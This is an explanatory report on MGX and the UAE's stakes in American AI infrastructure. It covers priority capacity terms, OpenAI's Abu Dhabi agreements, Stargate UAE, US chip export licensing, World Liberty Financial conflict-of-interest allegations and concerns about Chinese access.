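Owners and customers can agree in advance on who gets capacity first. In France, MGX is developing Campus AI with Bpifrance, a state investment bank, and Mistral, a French developer of AI models. The campus could reach 3 gigawatts, and Mistral will get priority access, according to Varghese. The National also names Nvidia as a partner. The terms aren't public, including how much capacity Mistral's priority covers and whether it will pay less than other customers.

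No comparable term favouring MGX or the UAE has surfaced in the American ventures. Stargate was supposed to build data centres for OpenAI. AIP promised at its launch to give a range of companies "full access on a non-exclusive basis", which makes a reserved share unlikely, although individual leases could still contain one. Aligned rents its data centres to large cloud companies and other businesses.

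The best-known condition on the UAE's American investments comes from the two countries' 2025 agreement. Under it, the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, according to David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, 2025). MGX's purchases may count towards that commitment. If so, the UAE might benefit from owning American data centres by gaining permission to build at home, even without reserved capacity in Texas or Virginia.

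### Could MGX cut off a developer?

MGX is very unlikely to pressure a developer by cutting off computing capacity that the developer already leases. Denial of computing power is the most serious worry about MGX's infrastructure, but leases for large data centres commonly run for ten years or more, and a landlord can't end one because a shareholder has fallen out with the tenant. The landlord would also lose the rent it uses to pay its lenders, who could take the building if the owners defaulted.

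MGX would also need its partners to agree. BlackRock invests for clients who want a return, and Microsoft and Nvidia both own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX holds stakes in both developers and in SpaceX, so it would be damaging one of its own investments. The American data centres are under US law, so a tenant could ask a court to enforce its lease, and the President can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to put national-defence contracts first.

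AI developers also have alternatives. OpenAI added more than 3 gigawatts of capacity in the 90 days before its April 2026 announcement, nearly half of Aligned's built and planned capacity. It also has computing deals with Amazon and Google. Tenants sometimes have more power than their landlords. When OpenAI put a project in Narvik, Norway, on hold, Microsoft took over the lease, and one person told the Financial Times that Microsoft was the better tenant because it was more creditworthy.

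MGX could have more influence over buildings that nobody has leased yet. Sites with enough electricity are scarce, and a developer that has to wait an extra year for one may fall behind. If two companies offered similar rent for the same Aligned campus, MGX could argue for the one it preferred. Its partners would lose little by agreeing, and the rejected company might never learn why. There is no evidence that MGX has done this, and as far as is known, it couldn't make the choice alone.

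## Whether the investments bring chips, computing power and models

MGX's American data centres put no computing power in the UAE. The country could gain four kinds of access to AI at home, which differ greatly in value. The simplest is the use of a finished model such as ChatGPT, which almost any company can buy. The second is a model that runs on computers inside the customer's own country, so that its data stays there. The third is advanced chips, which are worth more because their owner can train new models or rent the chips out. The fourth is developers' research methods and their models' weights, which they guard most closely. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission.

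| Kind of access | What the UAE had by late 2026 | Who received it | Who granted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | OpenAI's products, and apparently Anthropic's | Abu Dhabi's government, its state oil company, G42, Mubadala and apparently MGX | The developers |
| Models on local computers | An OpenAI service on chips in the UAE | Business, government and education customers | OpenAI |
| Advanced chips | Purchases without a licence | The UAE government, G42, its unit Core42 and eight American companies; MGX still needs licences | The US government |
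| Weights and research methods | Nothing on record | No known recipient | Nobody |

### OpenAI's agreements with Abu Dhabi

G42 and Mubadala were already using OpenAI's products by November 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Internet address records that The Intercept reviewed suggest that G42 and MGX have set up staff access to Anthropic's Claude. Neither firm would have needed to own shares for this, since developers sell the same access to any business.

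In August 2026 OpenAI began offering "inference residency" in the UAE. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. OpenAI processes eligible customers' prompts and files only on chips inside the country, although logins and some other functions may still run abroad. At launch the service covered only GPT-5.2. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* pointed out that the newer GPT-5.6 models didn't support it, so customers who wanted those models had to let their data leave the country.

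On November 2, 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, which Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) sets out:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, with help from G42's subsidiary Inception42.
- Abu Dhabi's government will translate some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits.
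- Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to find investments and assess their risks, again with Inception42.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will work together for five years to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and education in the UAE.

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the permit project was already running a pilot on food imports. The permit and ADNOC projects both run OpenAI's models on chips in the UAE. MGX isn't named as a party to any of the four agreements, but its two founding partners are, with G42 taking part through its subsidiary.

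No report shows that one deal was a condition of another, but the timing invites suspicion. OpenAI told investors in its new funding round, which MGX was in talks to join, that it wanted signatures by the end of October. The Abu Dhabi agreements followed on the next Monday. Talks on UAE computing capacity were probably going on in the same weeks, though Dina traces the report of those talks to one person's account to CNBC.

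In the capacity talks, OpenAI was the customer, seeking computing power that the UAE could offer. By itself, such a deal would bring the UAE rental income but no new rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI might pay some of the rent with money that UAE funds had just invested in it. None of the November agreements, as announced, covers new capacity for OpenAI.

### Stargate UAE

The largest project that OpenAI and the UAE share is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre near Abu Dhabi. It is named after the American venture that MGX helped to announce, but it has a different group of partners. These are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and MGX has no announced role in the project.

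G42 is building the site through its data-centre company, Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) and *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's official site. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, G42 will be OpenAI's landlord and also own the most valuable equipment in the building.

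Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The two governments said at the campus's unveiling in May 2025 that its computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Under this rule, an Emirati ministry would normally use the chips as a customer of one of these providers.

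Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are late. Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that construction was "going full steam ahead". On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no working capacity. It projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for about January 2028. Epoch may have missed a partial opening, because its newest satellite image was a year old. In August, tbreak had reported that the site was starting to come online.

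War has also changed the plan for the larger campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people, says officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across several sites and may put some of it underground. G42 said the work was going as planned.

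### How the UAE got permission to buy chips

The US government decides whether G42 can put American chips in the data centres it builds. Under President Biden, it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to the UAE because officials feared that China would obtain them.

President Trump agreed to loosen this control when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two countries planned for the UAE to receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump team approves Nvidia chip sales for US projects in UAE*. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The value of the chips was to match the value of the UAE's investment dollar for dollar, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

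The United States issued the first chip licences for the UAE in October 2025, only after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment, according to Arabian Business. The licences covered chips for American companies' data centres in the UAE, but none for G42.

G42's turn came on November 19, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that it could buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the first phase of Stargate UAE needs

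35,000 × (200 ÷ 100) = 70,000 chips,

or twice what G42 could buy under the licence. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

That month the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for G42, Core42 and the UAE's government agencies. It did the same for eight American companies operating in the UAE, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI. Eastland and King point out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule sets no limit on how many chips they can buy.

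MGX isn't on the list, so it still needs a licence, which the department could refuse. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), says of MGX only that the department "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving it for chips and servers going to the UAE. The rule doesn't explain why it names an investment firm. MGX may plan to own chips in the UAE, but no application is public.

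### Weights and research methods

No known agreement gives MGX, G42 or the UAE government the weights of commercial models from OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic, or a right to those companies' research like the one Microsoft negotiated with OpenAI.

OpenAI must nevertheless load GPT-5.2's weights onto machines in the UAE to provide its local service, because a chip can't run a model without them. Customers see only the model's answers, but whoever runs the building, or an outside hacker, could in principle try to steal the weights. OpenAI has to rely on encryption and physical security to stop them. Just Security warned that the July rule could make the weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less legal authority over data centres in the UAE and less information about them.

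### Whether the stakes made the difference

Other countries got similar access without large stakes in American AI developers. The UAE had to bargain for chips that most of these countries, including most of Europe, could buy without permission. The Commerce Department enforces its country-based licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and exempts close allies.

OpenAI similarly doesn't require a stake from the countries it works with. Its local inference service was available in Europe as well as the UAE. Stargate UAE was the first partnership in a programme that OpenAI offers to "interested governments" in general, according to *Introducing Stargate UAE*. OpenAI also planned a data centre in Norway before putting the project on hold. MGX's stake may still have helped the UAE become the first partner.

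MGX's stake in Anthropic makes it harder to argue that its shares bring access. It is MGX's most valuable disclosed stake, but it has apparently brought only ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic isn't among the eight American companies in the July rule, and it has no known counterpart to Stargate UAE.

The evidence that the UAE's investments as a whole brought the chips is much stronger. Washington tied the first licences to them, and the July rule cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, in AI and other industries. The UAE's ambassador also mentioned Emirati investment in American data centres when he welcomed G42's licence in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025). But the rule gives other reasons, including military cooperation and the UAE's support in the war against Iran. It also isn't public whether MGX's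 shares in AI developers, as opposed to its data centres, count towards the $1.4 trillion.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, invested $3 billion in xAI's January 2026 funding round. The two companies have agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres together and to deploy xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia. At first glance, this resembles what critics suspect MGX of doing, which is investing to gain access to computing power and models.

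Humain and xAI announced their data-centre partnership in November 2025, before Humain invested in xAI, and Humain described the investment as building on the partnership, according to its press release in Wamda's *HUMAIN takes significant minority stake in xAI through $3 billion Series E*. They may have negotiated both at once. But a company that needs computing power and a country with cheap energy have reason to work together even without a share purchase, and the partnership may have led to the investment instead of the other way round.

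Humain is a more useful comparison on chips, because in two cases access to them did not track investment. On the same day in November 2025, Humain and G42 received permission to buy the same number of chips, even though MGX had been investing in OpenAI for a year and Humain had not yet announced its stake in xAI. By July 2026 Humain had its stake, but the new rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing.

### The stablecoin and World Liberty Financial

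Critics suspect that access to chips came through a different kind of investment, MGX's $2 billion stake in Binance. MGX paid for the stake with USD1, a digital token from World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. CNBC highlighted the payment when the July rule appeared, in a report reprinted as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

USD1 is a stablecoin, meaning its issuer promises to exchange each token for a dollar. The issuer holds the dollars in the meantime and can keep the interest. At an illustrative interest rate of 4%, $2 billion would earn World Liberty $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

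In a second deal, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, according to a Senate resolution summarised in congress.wiki's *Condemning and calling for the reversal of President Trump's decision* (2026). The resolution alleges that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities linked to Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. G42 executives ran the company that made the purchase, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news.

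Senator Elizabeth Warren, who introduced the resolution, argues that these payments explain how the UAE has been treated. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said Trump had made $263 million from the World Liberty deal and mentioned this alongside the favours for G42 and MGX. World Liberty denies that the investment bought any influence over policy. Trump said in February 2026 that he hadn't known about the investment and that his sons handled the business.

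The President's family profited from a foreign official whose companies needed the administration's permission, which is a conflict of interest whether or not anyone made a bargain. The evidence that the money caused the approvals is circumstantial. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for its first licence and received none of the licences issued in October 2025. Humain, which has no known stake in World Liberty, then got the same number of chips. Warren's case is stronger for July 2026, when the administration favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and singled out MGX without giving a reason. Even if she is right, the approvals would have resulted from cryptocurrency deals rather than MGX's shares in OpenAI, SpaceX or Anthropic.

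### The dispute over China

The main security objection concerns G42's past ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. G42 agreed to give up those ties to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break with China completely, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The Straits Times reports that the UAE also promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

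China could benefit from chips in the UAE if someone smuggled them out or if a Chinese company rented them over the internet. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in government, said on X that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China". He also thought the exports would worsen a shortage of chips in the United States.

The July rule makes renting easier to hide. Just Security explains that American officials had restricted Chinese use of G42's chips through conditions in its licences. G42 no longer needs licences. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that exporters still need a licence if the chips are for a company with a Chinese parent, or if they know that the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass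 destruction. Neither requirement seems to cover a Chinese firm that rents computing power for an ordinary commercial product.

G42's defenders reply that the company monitors its own customers. In February 2026 it announced a system for tracking its chips cryptographically and verifying who uses them. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that the chief executive of Core42 made a similar case for the July rule and disputed what he called inaccurate commentary. If the tracking system works as described, it would directly address the problem of remote rental. But it is voluntary, which makes it a weaker safeguard than a licence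 condition that Washington can enforce.

Others see the relationship as mutual dependence. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the chip approvals as part of American "Compute Diplomacy". The UAE needs American chips, and American companies want Gulf money, energy and customers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, expected American cloud companies to own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, which would leave the UAE unable to use most of them without American cooperation.

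This dependence is becoming less one-sided. When G42 needed a licence for every order, the United States could ask for concessions each time. G42 can now buy as many chips as suppliers will sell it, and it would keep them even if the United States reversed its policy. Just Security concludes that the administration gave up control over computing power for very little in return.

The one deadline Washington has kept is April 6, 2027, when G42's and Core42's approvals expire unless the two firms become American companies or successfully reapply. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give the US government more oversight of a company that Sheikh Tahnoon now controls.
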